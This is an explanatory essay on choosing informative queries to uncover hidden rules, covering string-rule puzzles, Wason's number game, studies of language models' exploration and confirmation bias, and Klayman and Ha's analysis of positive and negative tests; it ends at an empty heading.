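Any two of the four columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. If capitals moved forward only in strings with spaces, the P in `Papa` would stay the same while the R in `Red fox` would become S. Six strings are enough to do this for ten such features.

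The case for stopping at pairs rests on studies of software failures. *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) reports that NIST's studies from 1999 to 2004 found that one or two parameters caused most failures, and that progressively fewer involved three or more. NIST puts the maximum at about six. These faults were accidental, but a puzzle designer can choose a three-way interaction on purpose, so the figures are only weak evidence about hidden rules.

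### Testing several features at once or one at a time

The mixed-string solver saved turns by testing several features with each query. A single query, `b Aazb`, could have separated all eleven hypotheses, because each predicts a different output for it (the hidden rule gives `cabAc`). But this only works if the solver has thought of all eleven. Otherwise, it has to work out from one answer which part of the rule caused which change.

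That can go wrong even when the answers look easy to read. Consider a rule that keeps the letters in order, deletes spaces and replaces each letter according to a list: a stays a, b becomes c, z becomes b, capital A becomes d, and c becomes capital A. It turns `abz` into `acb` and `Ab c` into `dcA`, exactly like the hidden rule. Most solvers would rightly consider this rule less plausible than a reversal and a shift, but the two answers don't rule it out. The single-letter solver's query `a` does, because the hidden rule returns `b` and this one would return `a`.

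Changing one feature of the input at a time makes it easier to tell what changed the output. If `zebra` gives `bscfa` and `Zebra` gives `bscfZ`, the capital must have caused the difference. But changing only one feature of a string can be hard. Adding a second b to get `zebbra` also changes the length from odd to even. `zebba` is a better comparison because it replaces the r with the second b and keeps the length at five.

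For four features, a base string and four single changes take five queries, the same number as the pairwise table. The single changes never test two of the features together. The pairwise strings test features together, but no two of these strings differ in only one of the four features, so a surprising answer is harder to explain. With ten features, single changes take eleven queries, while the pairwise table takes six.

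Combining features in one input also makes more sense when the rule returns a full output than when it returns only yes or no. A full output often lets the solver see several effects separately, such as the unchanged capital, the missing spaces and the two copies of f in `npTfft`. If a yes-or-no rule accepts `zebra` but rejects `Ze bra 7`, the reason could be the capital, the spaces, the digit or the length.

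Combining features can still save queries in a yes-or-no task if the solver expects most features not to matter. The solver can add four features to an accepted string at once. If the answer is still yes, probably none of the four matters, unless two of them cancel each other out. If the answer is no and only one feature caused it, the solver can find it with two more queries by halving the list each time.

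### Looking for an input that separates two rules

A solver can look for an input on which its current hypothesis and a specific rival give different outputs, instead of going through a list of features. In program synthesis, this is called a distinguishing input. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) defines the query as taking a candidate function and checking whether another function gives the same outputs on all inputs so far but a different output on a new one.

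*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) automates this search for small programs without loops. The method combines components from a library into a program that fits all the examples. It then uses a constraint solver, software that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, to look for a second program that also fits and an input for which the two programs give different outputs. The method adds that input and its true output to the examples and repeats the search. If no such second program exists, all programs that fit the examples and can be built from the library give the same outputs, so the method can stop.

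One application was deobfuscating malware, where an analyst can run a program but can hardly read it. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* describes the approach as suitable when no complete specification is available or when checking a program against one takes a lot of computation. Someone trying to find a hidden rule is in a similar position.

People can use the method without a constraint solver. After `abz` and `Ab c`, the mixed-string solver might ask what else could have put the letters in that order. One possibility is Sort backwards, which sorts from z to a. The query `ba` tests it, because the hidden rule gives `bc` and Sort backwards gives `cb`. The solver could then ask what else might explain which letters remained, which leads to No repeats and the query `aa`. Each such query rules out at least one of the two rules. It may not be the most informative query available,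 but the solver can find it without assigning probabilities to every hypothesis.

An online demonstration for *Programming Not Only By Example* (Peleg, Shoham and Yahav, 2018) gives two example pairs, `John Smith` to `J.S.` and `Alice Bob` to `A.B.`, and twelve candidate programs fit both. The input `Mary Jane Watson` separates programs that take the initials of all words (`M.J.W.`), of the first and last words (`M.W.`) or of the first two words (`M.J.`).

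After the number of words is changed, three of the five programs shown still give the same output, `M.J.W.`, because every word in that name starts with a capital. `Ludwig van Beethoven` would separate them because "van" is lower-case. Taking the first letter of every word gives `L.v.B.`, making the initials upper-case gives `L.V.B.`, and taking only capitalized words gives `L.B.`.

The method can only find rival rules that the solver or the program library can express. A solver who hasn't thought of a rule that treats strings over ten characters differently won't look for an input that exposes it. This is a reason to save a query for an input unlike all the earlier ones, even if it doesn't test a particular rival.

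### A plan for five turns and one for twenty

With five turns, there is no room to test every feature separately. A reasonable plan is:

1. Query `zebra`, an unsorted string that includes both ends of the alphabet.
2. Query `see  Tom`, which adds a capital in the middle, a double space, a repeated letter and an even length.
3. If the task allows digits and punctuation, query `b2-Z9` with a leading space. The hidden rule gives `9Z-2c`. Otherwise, use a distinguishing input against the most plausible rival.
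4. Write down a prediction for a very different string, then query it. `Pack my box with jugs` has five words and 17 letters, and should give `thvkiujxypcznldbP`.
5. Use the last turn to investigate anything that remains unexplained.

The unusual string comes fourth so that a query remains to investigate a surprising answer. If an earlier answer is confusing, the solver should switch to simpler inputs instead of continuing with the plan. It could query `a` to find the shift, since order can't affect a single character, or `ab` to find the order once it knows the shift.

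With twenty turns, a solver can afford to separate causes before it looks for interactions:

- **Turns 1 and 2:** `zebra` and `a`.
- **Turns 3 to 9:** one change to `zebra` at a time, such as `Zebra`, a leading space, `ze bra`, `zebba`, `zebras`, `zeb7a` and `zeb-a`.
- **Turns 10 to 13:** the other four strings in the pairwise table.
- **Turns 14 to 17:** distinguishing inputs against the rivals that still seem plausible.
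- **Turns 18 to 20:** a long or otherwise unusual string with a written prediction, and two turns to follow up a surprise.

Many of these queries will be unnecessary if the rule is simple. When each turn counts against the solver, it should skip any query that isn't needed to rule out a plausible alternative rule.

### How solvers choose inputs in practice

No published study seems to count how often models or people vary case, spaces or length when they test a string rule. Yin and colleagues report how often people solved their ciphers, but not which strings they tried. Wu and colleagues read the transcripts of ten models on ten string rules and ten numerical ones, and found that models tended to do better when they kept trying a wide range of inputs for longer. Successful models also started with more similar queries from task to task, which mildly supports using a standard first string.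 But these are impressions from transcripts, without counts by type of input, and a stronger model might both choose a wider range of inputs and reason better about the answers.

*Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) tested seven older models on 174 hidden equations with three to five variables. The models could set the variables and see the result. In the hand-labelled runs, models without guidance or examples changed exactly one variable in only about 22% of their exploration steps. With guidance that included an instruction to do so, the share rose to about 92%.

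Without worked examples, the full guidance raised the success rate of six of the seven models. However, it also included fixed stages of work, instructions for analysing the answers and checks on the models' hypotheses. A narrower comparison added only the exploration advice to the fixed stages. The success rate rose for five models, with Qwen2.5-32B going from 11.5% to 20.1%, and stayed the same for one. GPT-4o fell from 21.3% to 18.4%, a difference of five equations.

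Changing one variable at a time seems to help many, but not all, of these models. The 22% figure isn't a direct measure of poor queries, because the researchers labelled both exact repeats and every step that changed several variables as non-strategic. Repeats waste queries, but a step that changes several variables can be the most informative one available, as the string queries above show.

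## The view that solvers fail because they choose poor queries

The basic argument for blaming poor queries when a solver fails is that an answer can rule out a hypothesis only if the hypothesis predicted a different answer. Poor queries, like the three-letter strings in the opening game, therefore limit what a solver can work out, however much it reasons afterward. Many who hold this view also think that people and language models make the predictable mistake of mostly submitting inputs they expect to fit their current hypothesis.

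In a yes-or-no task, a query is a positive test if the solver's current hypothesis predicts a yes, and a negative test if it predicts a no. The habit of making mostly positive tests is called confirmation bias, although the term has other meanings and studies measure the habit in different ways.

### Wason's number game

The classic evidence comes from Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule about the relation between three numbers. To find the rule, the students wrote down triples of their own, each with a reason for choosing it, and Wason told them whether each triple fitted. They kept a written record, so they didn't have to remember earlier answers. They could announce a rule once they felt "highly confident". If it was wrong, they continued until they found the rule,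 gave up or reached the 45-minute limit.

The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". More obvious rules, such as "increasing by two", accept only some of the triples that this rule accepts. A student who believes that the numbers must go up by two can therefore test 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, and so on, and always get a yes. To find out that this hypothesis is too narrow, the student has to test a triple that breaks it and still gets a yes, such as 1, 4, 9. A triple that gets a no, such as 6, 4, 2, doesn't show this, because "increasing by two" also predicts a no.

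Of the 29 students, six announced the correct rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. Ten of the 22 were right on their second attempt. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, 21 students eventually found the rule.

One first-year student began with 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four got a yes, and she announced that each number is two more than the last. If the candidates are "increasing by two", "increasing in equal steps" and "increasing", these four queries were wasted, because each triple fits all three rules. She then announced three more wrong rules, all about equal steps. Her tenth triple, 1, 4, 9, was the first with unequal steps. It got a yes, and she announced the correct rule.

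A third-year student who got the rule right the first time also started with even numbers rising in equal steps. But the yes to her fifth triple, 2, 6, 8, showed that the steps need not be equal, and the yes to her seventh, 1, 17, 23, showed that the numbers need not be even.

Wason checked each reason against the triple it explained and every later triple, up to the first announcement. He then divided the number of triples incompatible with the reasons by the number compatible with them. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students whose first announcement was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong, a difference that chance would very rarely produce (p = 0.0002). Fifteen of the 22 had no incompatible triples. At the second announcement, the ratio was 0.50 for those who were right and 0.19 for those who were wrong, but chance is a more plausible explanation for this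 difference (p = 0.08).

These figures fit the view well, but they don't isolate the choice of queries. The six successful students also tested more triples before announcing, 8.0 on average against 3.7, so they may have succeeded because they waited longer. The ratio also partly depends on waiting, because each reason stays in the count. A student who keeps going and changes hypothesis collects incompatible triples without ever testing one that breaks her current hypothesis. For instance, the first-year student gave "even numbers in order of magnitude" as her reason for two triples, and 1, 3, 5 conflicts with both. Counting each reason against each later triple gives her two incompatible pairs and eight compatible ones, a ratio of 0.25, although none of her four triples broke the rule she was about to announce.

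Wason considered another possible explanation, that the students assumed only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6, as in the number-series puzzles they knew from tests. That might explain a first wrong announcement, but nine students made at least two, and by the second they knew that a rule could fit all their triples and still be wrong. He also argued that solvers can test a hypothesis without thinking of a rival rule, by taking a triple that got a yes and changing it so that it no longer fits the hypothesis.

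Some students in the experiment failed because they did not use an answer that had already ruled out their hypothesis, rather than because they chose poor queries. Three students heard that their rule was wrong and later announced the same rule in different words. One of them first announced that "the central figure is the mean of the two external ones", and later that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gives the third.

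### Language models play the game

In April 2026, Jhaveri and colleagues published a version of the game for language models that removes the choice of when to announce a rule. The model states a guess before each of its 45 tests, without learning whether the guess is right, and it solves the game if any guess is correct. It can't fail by committing too early, so a failure must come from its queries or from the hypotheses it draws from the answers.

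The test set has 80 games, built from four groups of four rules, ranging from "all end with 1" to "at least one odd", and five starting triples for each group. Each triple fits all four rules in its group and starts four games, one with each rule hidden. The study tested eight models but counts them as eleven, because three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family played both with and without thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

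Confirmation bias was measured as the ratio of negative to positive tests, using the totals over all games. A test was positive if the triple fitted the solver's latest guess and negative if it did not. To check this, a second language model turned each guess into a short Python program, which was run on the next triple. Solved games were counted only up to the first correct guess. A ratio of 0.50 means that one test in three was negative. This measure is simpler than Wason's because it compares each triple only with the latest guess.

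Each model played with a standard prompt and with two others that adapt methods psychologists had tried on people:

- **Dual-Goal** gives the model two rules to find. Triples that fit the hidden rule belong to a group named DAX and all others to a group named MED, and the model has to describe both groups. The answer to each test is "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no. This carries the same information, but a no now counts as an example of something the model is trying to describe.
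- **Think-in-Opposites** asks the model to pick a feature of the example, imagine a triple with the opposite feature, and test that triple. If the example increases, for instance, the model might test a triple that decreases.

The table gives the share of games solved, followed by the ratio of negative to positive tests.

| Model | Standard prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
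| **With thinking mode** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21%, 0.15 | 36%, 0.35 | 40%, 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34%, 0.19 | 48%, 0.26 | 58%, 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41%, 0.14 | 61%, 0.54 | 60%, 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35%, 0.32 | 46%, 0.48 | 50%, 0.61 |
| QwQ-32B | 50%, 0.36 | 59%, 0.37 | 58%, 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73%, 0.66 | 78%, 0.75 | 78%, 0.77 |
| **Without thinking mode** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6%, 0.35 | 6%, 0.30 | 8%, 0.57 |
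| Qwen3-14B | 23%, 0.72 | 29%, 0.90 | 13%, 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33%, 0.50 | 36%, 0.63 | 10%, 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21%, 0.37 | 38%, 0.50 | 20%, 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 11%, 0.25 | 16%, 0.17 | 14%, 0.34 |

All of these models made more positive than negative tests. Runs with a higher ratio of negative to positive tests tended to solve more games, and Jhaveri and colleagues found this correlation both with and without thinking mode. Wason's experiment also linked negative tests with success, but the correlation doesn't show that the tests cause the success, because a stronger model could be better at both choosing triples and interpreting the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had the highest success rate with every prompt and is probably the strongest model in the table at most other tasks too. The evidence is also weaker than the number of points suggests, since each model appears three times,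 once per prompt.

Comparing each model's solved games with its own unsolved ones keeps differences between models from affecting the result. With the standard prompt, four of the six thinking models had a higher ratio in the games they solved. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 0.85 in solved games and 0.56 in unsolved ones. The two smallest Qwen3 models had lower ratios in solved games (0.10 and 0.13) than in unsolved ones (0.15 and 0.19). So the link between the ratio and solving the game is less consistent within models than the overall correlation suggests.

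### Thinking mode raises success and lowers the ratio

The main objection is that the same table shows gains that better querying, by this measure, can't explain. Thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41%, while its ratio of negative to positive tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14, or from one negative test in three to about one in eight. The two smaller Qwen3 models also solved more games in thinking mode while making proportionally fewer negative tests.

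The success rates even understate the gain. Without thinking mode, Qwen3-32B solved 26 games, but in 18 of them its first guess was right, before it had tested anything. With thinking mode it solved 33, and 12 of those with the first guess. So 8 solutions came after testing without thinking mode, and 21 with it. (GPT-4o, with the standard prompt, solved 9 games, all with its first guess. Its tests led to nothing.)

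A defender of the view can reasonably reply that the ratio is a poor measure of good querying. It counts a test as negative whenever the triple doesn't fit the latest guess, even if the model made a mistake. Without thinking mode, Qwen3-32B wrote about seven tokens (short pieces of text) per turn, hardly more than the triple or the guess, so some of its negative tests may have been mistakes. A positive test can also expose a wrong hypothesis, as the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed in 1987. And a model may be considering a rival hypothesis it hasn't stated. When Jhaveri and colleagues had Qwen3-8B make 100 of its guesses again, ten times each, from the same point in the game, the new guesses agreed with the original 82% of the time.

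Thinking mode may therefore have improved the queries in a way that the ratio doesn't measure. But the correlation between querying and success uses the same ratio, so dismissing the ratio to answer the objection also discards much of the evidence for the view.

### What the two prompts change

The prompt experiments are better evidence than the correlation because the prompt changes while the model and the games stay the same. In thinking models, Dual-Goal raised success by 15 percentage points and Think-in-Opposites by 12. Both prompts also raised the ratio, and all four changes were far larger than chance would normally produce. The prompts therefore caused the models to solve more games, whatever the reason.

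The headline average rise from 42% to 56% matches only the results for the six thinking models, averaged over the two prompts. Averaged the same way, all eleven models rose from 32% to 39%. Models without thinking mode rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal. Keeping track of two rules may have been too hard for them without writing out any reasoning.

It is harder to tell whether the prompts worked by improving the queries. The Think-in-Opposites prompt also tells the model what to infer from the answers. If the opposite triple still fits, the feature is probably irrelevant, and if it doesn't, the feature may be crucial. Dual-Goal makes the model describe the triples that don't fit, which could help it find the right rule even from the same tests. The prompts also changed how much some models reasoned. Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as much per turn with Dual-Goal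 as with the standard prompt, although QwQ-32B wrote less with Think-in-Opposites and still solved more games.

Success often rises where the ratio rises, as it should if the prompts worked only by producing more negative tests, but there are clear exceptions. QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59% with Think-in-Opposites, while its ratio barely changed. For models without a thinking mode, the same prompt raised success but did not reliably change the ratio.

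Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most striking exception. With Dual-Goal, it solved 14 of the 15 games with rules about signs, such as "all negative", up from 6, while its ratio barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.52. In the 15 games about odd and even numbers, its ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.88, but it solved 8 games instead of 13. Some of this may be luck, since there were so few games, but Dual-Goal seems to help with some kinds of rule for reasons other than the share of negative tests.

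The interventions show that advice can improve rule-finding, and that models often make more negative tests when they follow it. Measuring how much of the improvement comes from the queries would require changing the queries without changing the solver. Experiments that give one solver's data to another try to do this.

### Training a model to choose better tests

Jhaveri and colleagues used a second method that came closer to changing only the queries. They recorded what a model wrote when choosing tests under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then trained a model to write the same after seeing only the standard prompt. The training data had 72,000 such turns, from 1,600 games with other rules, and no turns in which the model stated a guess.

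After training on its own recorded tests, Qwen3-32B rose from 41% to 64% on the standard prompt, slightly above the 61% it had reached with the special prompt. Its ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.33. Qwen3-8B, trained on the larger model's tests, rose from 21% to 59%, and its ratio from 0.15 to 0.38. These gains are large for training that never showed the models how to state a rule, and they are probably the study's strongest evidence for the view.

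But the recorded turns included the teacher's reasoning before each test. The teacher presumably discussed what earlier answers ruled out, so the student could also have learned to interpret answers better. One comparison suggests it did. When Qwen3-8B learned from the larger model's tests with the standard prompt, its success rate doubled to 44%, but the rise in its ratio, to 0.22, could easily be due to chance.

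The trained models also played a game based on an experiment with children. Some objects in a set, called "blickets", switch on a machine, and the solver must work out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs at least one of them, all of them or exactly one. Qwen3-32B solved 57% of these games before the number-game training and 77% after it, and its ratio rose from 0.54 to 0.88. Qwen3-8B, trained on its own tests, improved only from 32% to 34%, which is no evidence of transfer. With the Think-in-Opposites prompt and no training, Qwen3-32B solved 86%.

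The models also attempted competition mathematics problems, with up to five more tries after a wrong answer. The trained Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the AIME 2025 problems, against 33% for the untrained model. On a harder set, it solved 40%, against 30%. The gains for Qwen3-32B were small and could be due to chance. Jhaveri and colleagues take these results as a sign that the training helps with more than finding rules. They may be right, but the results don't support the view that poor queries are the problem. A mathematics problem has no hidden rule to query, so the training must have improved something else, perhaps how readily the model drops a failed idea.

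### Withholding the answers until the last turn

Yin and colleagues also argue that models choose poor queries, but for a different reason: models don't use what earlier answers revealed when they choose the next query. Their benchmark, Oracle, which appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, contains 96 hidden functions, 51 easy and 45 hard. The functions are of six kinds: computer programs, logic circuits, physical systems, ciphers, puzzles and opponents in games. Of 32 models, 19 passed an entry test and took the full benchmark in July and August 2025.

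OpenAI's o3 came first in five of the six kinds of function with ten turns, and in four with twenty. It scored over 70% on most of the easy functions and about 40% on most of the hard ones. Going from ten turns to twenty raised the average accuracy of the 19 models by more than 10 percentage points for programs, circuits and puzzles, but by very little for physics, ciphers and games. Yin and colleagues blame the models' poor arithmetic for the physics result and their poor exploration for the results on ciphers and games.

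More turns would do little for a solver that chooses poor queries, but they would also do little for one that misreads the answers. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns, because the models with twenty turns had two attempts at each test question instead of one. The results for ciphers are less uniform than the average suggests. On easy ciphers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24% with five turns, 31% with ten, and 56% with thirty turns and two attempts. On hard ones, it scored 11%, 8% and 3%.

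In a more direct test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini each had ten queries on circuits and ciphers but saw no answers until the last turn. Withholding the answers made almost no difference to their accuracy, although it should have lowered it if the models normally used each answer to choose the next query. Yin and colleagues conclude that even strong models fail to adapt their queries, and they write in a plain-language summary for the conference that today's AI "explores blindly".

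The published transcripts make this view plausible. On one cipher, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw each answer immediately and queried `a`, `b`, `c`, `z`, `Hello`, `word`, `book`, `cat`, `in` and `banana`. The cipher is called "Zigzag Cipher" in the benchmark, and zigzag ciphers normally rearrange letters without replacing them. If this one does, `a` would have come back unchanged, and querying `b`, `c` and `z` would have revealed nothing new about the order. The model got none of the test questions right.

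However, the result has at least two other explanations. A fixed plan may be about as good as an adaptive one on these tasks. The simplest ciphers, for instance, take only one well-chosen query, so a perfect solver would have no later queries to adapt. Or the models may fail to interpret the answers, in which case better queries wouldn't raise their scores much. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored only 8% on the hard ciphers with ten turns in the normal game, which left little room for a difference.

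The circuit transcript is an example of the ambiguity. The circuit had eight inputs, each 0 or 1. o4-mini first set all of them to 0, then switched on each input by itself, and used one more query to switch on the first two together. Yin and colleagues call this inefficient, but in their appendix they recommend almost the same plan as a systematic way to identify a circuit, with extra queries that combine several inputs if the circuit is deep. o4-mini's score of zero could mean that it needed more of those combinations, or that it had most of the information it needed and drew the wrong conclusions.

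A reminder did not help either. Yin and colleagues told three models at the end of each turn to explore efficiently by reflecting on earlier answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 62% to 66% on easy circuits but from 31% to 25% on easy ciphers, and the other results were similarly mixed. They see these results as evidence of a fundamental flaw. But the reminder was vague, whereas Think-in-Opposites, which describes how to construct the next query, did help the thinking models in the number game. The failure of a general reminder is therefore weak evidence about what more specific advice could do.

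### How much the human comparison can bear

According to Yin and colleagues, people do adapt their queries. Students of mathematics, physics and computer science from several leading universities tried some of the same functions. The table compares their accuracy with the best model's on some of the tasks.

| Task | Functions tried | People, 10 turns | Best model, 10 turns | People, 20 turns | Best model, 20 turns |
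|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ciphers | All | 100% | 64% | 100% | 61% |
| Hard ciphers | 3 | 67% | 0% | 67% | 13% |
| Easy circuits | 3 | 67% | 70% | 100% | 93% |
| Hard circuits | 3 | 67% | 47% | 67% | 83% |
| Hard programs | 2 | 3% | 53% | 21% | 76% |

On easy ciphers, people with ten queries answered every test question correctly. Ten queries are therefore enough, so the best model's failures on these ciphers weren't due to having too few. The result also weakens the argument that the tasks are unfair.

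The comparison doesn't support much more than that. Yin and colleagues don't give the number of participants, and many of the results rest on two to five functions. They summarise the results as a clear human lead in five of the six kinds of task, but on circuits the best model was ahead in two of the four comparisons. Most importantly, accuracy scores don't show whether people chose better queries or reasoned better about similar ones. Yin and colleagues report that people solved some functions in about five turns, which suggests good queries, but they give no count or examples. A stronger test would have withheld the answers from people too. If their accuracy had dropped while the models' stayed the same, that would have been evidence that people adapt and models don't.

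### When models mean to explore

All these results come from models of 2025 or earlier, but complaints about poor exploration continue in 2026. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), AI agents had up to 100 steps to explore three simulated environments before they received a task. The study counted how many important places, objects and states they found. Agents that explored first sometimes did worse at the task than agents that started it directly. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) finds that insufficient exploration holds agents back more than failing to retrieve what they have already seen. It suggests that agents explore too little because developers usually optimise them to finish a task in as few steps as possible. Neither study uses hidden rules, so at most they show that poor exploration may be a general problem.

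In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (September 2026), Akke, Yang and colleagues tested how five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments on seven datasets from biochemistry and materials research. For example, a model might have to choose a base, a ligand, a solvent, a concentration and a temperature for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, it proposed three to ten combinations and received their recorded results from the dataset. The model had to find the best combination but did not have to state a rule.

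The models' written reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases. To check whether their choices matched, Akke and colleagues had another model rate how much each piece of reasoning aimed at exploring. They compared this with three measures of the chosen combinations:

- **Novelty** is how much a combination differs from the most similar one already tested.
- **Rarity** is how seldom its ingredients and settings have appeared before.
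- **Coverage gain** is how many options the round tries for the first time.

When the models had a stronger intention to explore, their queries were no more novel or rare, and coverage was only slightly higher. They mostly chose combinations close to those already in their prompt, even when they had just planned to look elsewhere.

The models usually acted on their plans, at least in part. When a model hypothesised that something was worth exploring, it went on to choose at least one of the options it had named in 94% of cases. Akke and colleagues describe the problem as a lack of ability, because the models try to explore but are bad at recognising which choices would be informative. Adding an instruction to consider the whole search space and reduce uncertainty changed none of the measures.

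GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did choose much more uncertain combinations when the earlier results were removed from the prompt. In this part of the study, the models had a statistical tool that still learned from those results and could recommend candidates. Akke and colleagues therefore think that models keep their choices close to the examples they can see. If the same thing happens in hidden-rule tasks, a solver's early queries could make its later ones too similar to them, even when it plans to try something different. A stated plan to explore would then be weak evidence of good queries.

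This result applies only partly to finding a rule, because a solver looking for the best combination has a good reason to stay near successful ones, while a solver looking for a rule gains nothing from high scores. Removing the earlier results also had mixed effects on performance, so more exploration didn't always help.

The study also found a fault in how the models used the answers. Akke and colleagues estimated from the written reasoning how strongly a model believed in each option. If a solver updates its beliefs rationally, its current beliefs should not predict which way they will move next. But options that a model favoured strongly tended to lose support in the next round, which means that the model had given the latest results too much weight. This is almost the opposite of clinging to a first hypothesis, and no choice of queries would fix it.

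## When a test that expects a yes can expose a wrong hypothesis

The case against positive tests, which expect a yes, rests mostly on Wason's number game, where such tests could never show that the hypothesis "increasing by two" was too narrow. In other games, only a positive test can expose a wrong hypothesis. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, worked out when positive and negative tests can each do this, and concluded that people's preference for positive tests is often reasonable.

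### Five ways a hypothesis can relate to the rule

In a yes-or-no task, the hypothesis and the hidden rule each pick out a set of inputs. A wrong hypothesis can include inputs that the rule rejects, which only positive tests can find, or leave out inputs that the rule accepts, which only negative tests can find. Some wrong hypotheses have only one of these kinds of error.

The table pairs the hypothesis "increasing by two" with five possible hidden rules. The numbers run from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 triples. Six of them increase by two, so there are six possible positive tests and 994 negative ones. The last two columns count the tests whose answer would prove the hypothesis wrong.

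| Hidden rule | "Increasing by two" is | Triples that expose the error | Positive tests | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Too narrow | 1, 4, 9 (gets a yes) | 0 of 6 | 114 of 994 |
| Consecutive even numbers, increasing | Too broad | 1, 3, 5 (gets a no) | 3 of 6 | 0 of 994 |
| All even | Partly overlapping | 1, 3, 5 (gets a no) or 4, 6, 2 (gets a yes) | 3 of 6 | 122 of 994 |
| Decreasing | Disjoint | 1, 3, 5 (gets a no) or 6, 4, 2 (gets a yes) | 6 of 6 | 120 of 994 |
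| Increasing by two | Correct | None | 0 of 6 | 0 of 994 |

If the rule is "consecutive even numbers, increasing", a solver could submit all 994 negative tests and get the expected no every time. When the game opens with an example such as 2, 4, 6, the solver's hypothesis has to fit it, so the disjoint case shouldn't arise. A correct hypothesis passes every test, but the solver could only prove it correct by trying all 1,000 triples.

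Klayman and Ha therefore separate the advice to test inputs for which the hypothesis predicts a no from the similar-sounding advice to test inputs that are most likely to prove it wrong. In Wason's game, both lead to the same tests, but when the hypothesis is too broad, inputs for which it predicts a no cannot prove it wrong.

Even in Wason's game, most negative tests get the "no" that the solver expected. With the numbers in the table, a random negative test exposes the error about 11% of the time, so a solver choosing them at random would need about nine on average.

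### Why positive tests suit rules that accept few inputs

A solver doesn't know which row of the table applies, but it may have some idea of how many inputs the rule accepts and whether its hypothesis accepts about as many.

Suppose the hidden rule is "all even" and the hypothesis is "increasing". Of the 1,000 triples, 125 are all even, 120 are increasing, and 10 are both. A random positive test, which uses an increasing triple, gets a no in 110 of 120 cases (92%) and so proves the hypothesis wrong. A random negative test, which uses a triple that isn't increasing, gets a yes in only 115 of 880 cases (13%). The two kinds of error are almost equally common, but a positive test is more likely to find one because far fewer triples fit the hypothesis than don't.

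If the hypothesis and the rule each accept a share *p* of all inputs, a random positive test is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely as a random negative test to expose an error. It is five times as likely when *p* is one in six, and 99 times as likely when *p* is one in a hundred. When *p* is above one half, negative tests are more likely to expose an error. Klayman and Ha argue that people mostly investigate uncommon things, so positive tests are usually the more likely to do so. For instance, looking for cases of a rare disease among people believed to be at no risk is a slow way to find out that a theory of its causes is wrong.

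Only about one triple in six is increasing when the range of numbers is large, since three different numbers have six possible orders. The hypothesis "increasing by two" accepts far fewer triples, and all of them are increasing, so positive tests can't show that it is wrong in Wason's game.

This argument considers one hypothesis at a time. *Hypothesis Generation, Sparse Categories, and the Positive Test Strategy* (Navarro and Perfors, 2011) extends it to a solver that has many possible rules to eliminate but can think of only a few. Suppose 32 rules survive, each accepts a tenth of all inputs, and the solver has one of them in mind. About three of the 32 would accept a random input. If the solver instead picks an input that its own hypothesis accepts, about three of the other 31 will also accept it, for a total of about four. The split is then slightly more even, so the expected information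 gain rises from 0.45 to 0.54 bits.

The advantage disappears once the solver can list all the surviving hypotheses, because it can then look directly for a query that splits them in half. In the simplest version of the analysis, the advantage also depends on the rules accepting inputs independently of one another. Nested categories break this assumption. An eagle is a vertebrate, an animal and a living thing, so a solver that tests "vertebrate" with an eagle can't rule out either broader category.

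### One query can test two hypotheses

Whether a test is positive depends on which hypothesis the solver has in mind. Ryan Tweney and colleagues ran the original human version of the Dual-Goal game in 1980, asking people to look for a DAX rule and a MED rule. According to Klayman and Ha, they made even fewer negative tests than usual, yet did much better. They treated MED as a second hypothesis and ran positive tests of it. A triple such as 6, 4, 2 may be a positive test of someone's MED hypothesis, even though a researcher looking only at the DAX hypothesis would call it negative.

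Vallée-Tourangeau and New (1998), in *Rational Hypothesis-Testing Strategies in a Rule Discovery Task*, tried to make people value both answers without giving them a second rule. Their 62 students were given the example 2, 4, 6, in which the numbers stood for amounts of three chemicals, and had to find the rule "increasing". For half the students, a mixture that fitted the rule killed plague-carrying rats, so a yes was good news. For the other half, such a mixture killed elephant calves that researchers hoped to cure of a parasite, so a no was good news. Eight of 31 students found the rule in the rat version and 16 of 31 in the calf version.

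Students in the calf version tested more triples than the other group (12.3 on average, compared with 7.5), and a larger share of their triples got a no (62%, compared with 33%). But the two groups tested similar numbers of increasing triples with unequal steps, the kind that exposes the usual wrong hypotheses (1.9 and 1.5 on average, a difference that could easily be chance). The extra noes may have helped in another way, by showing students what all the rejected triples had in common. Testing more triples probably helped too.

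### FalsifyBench

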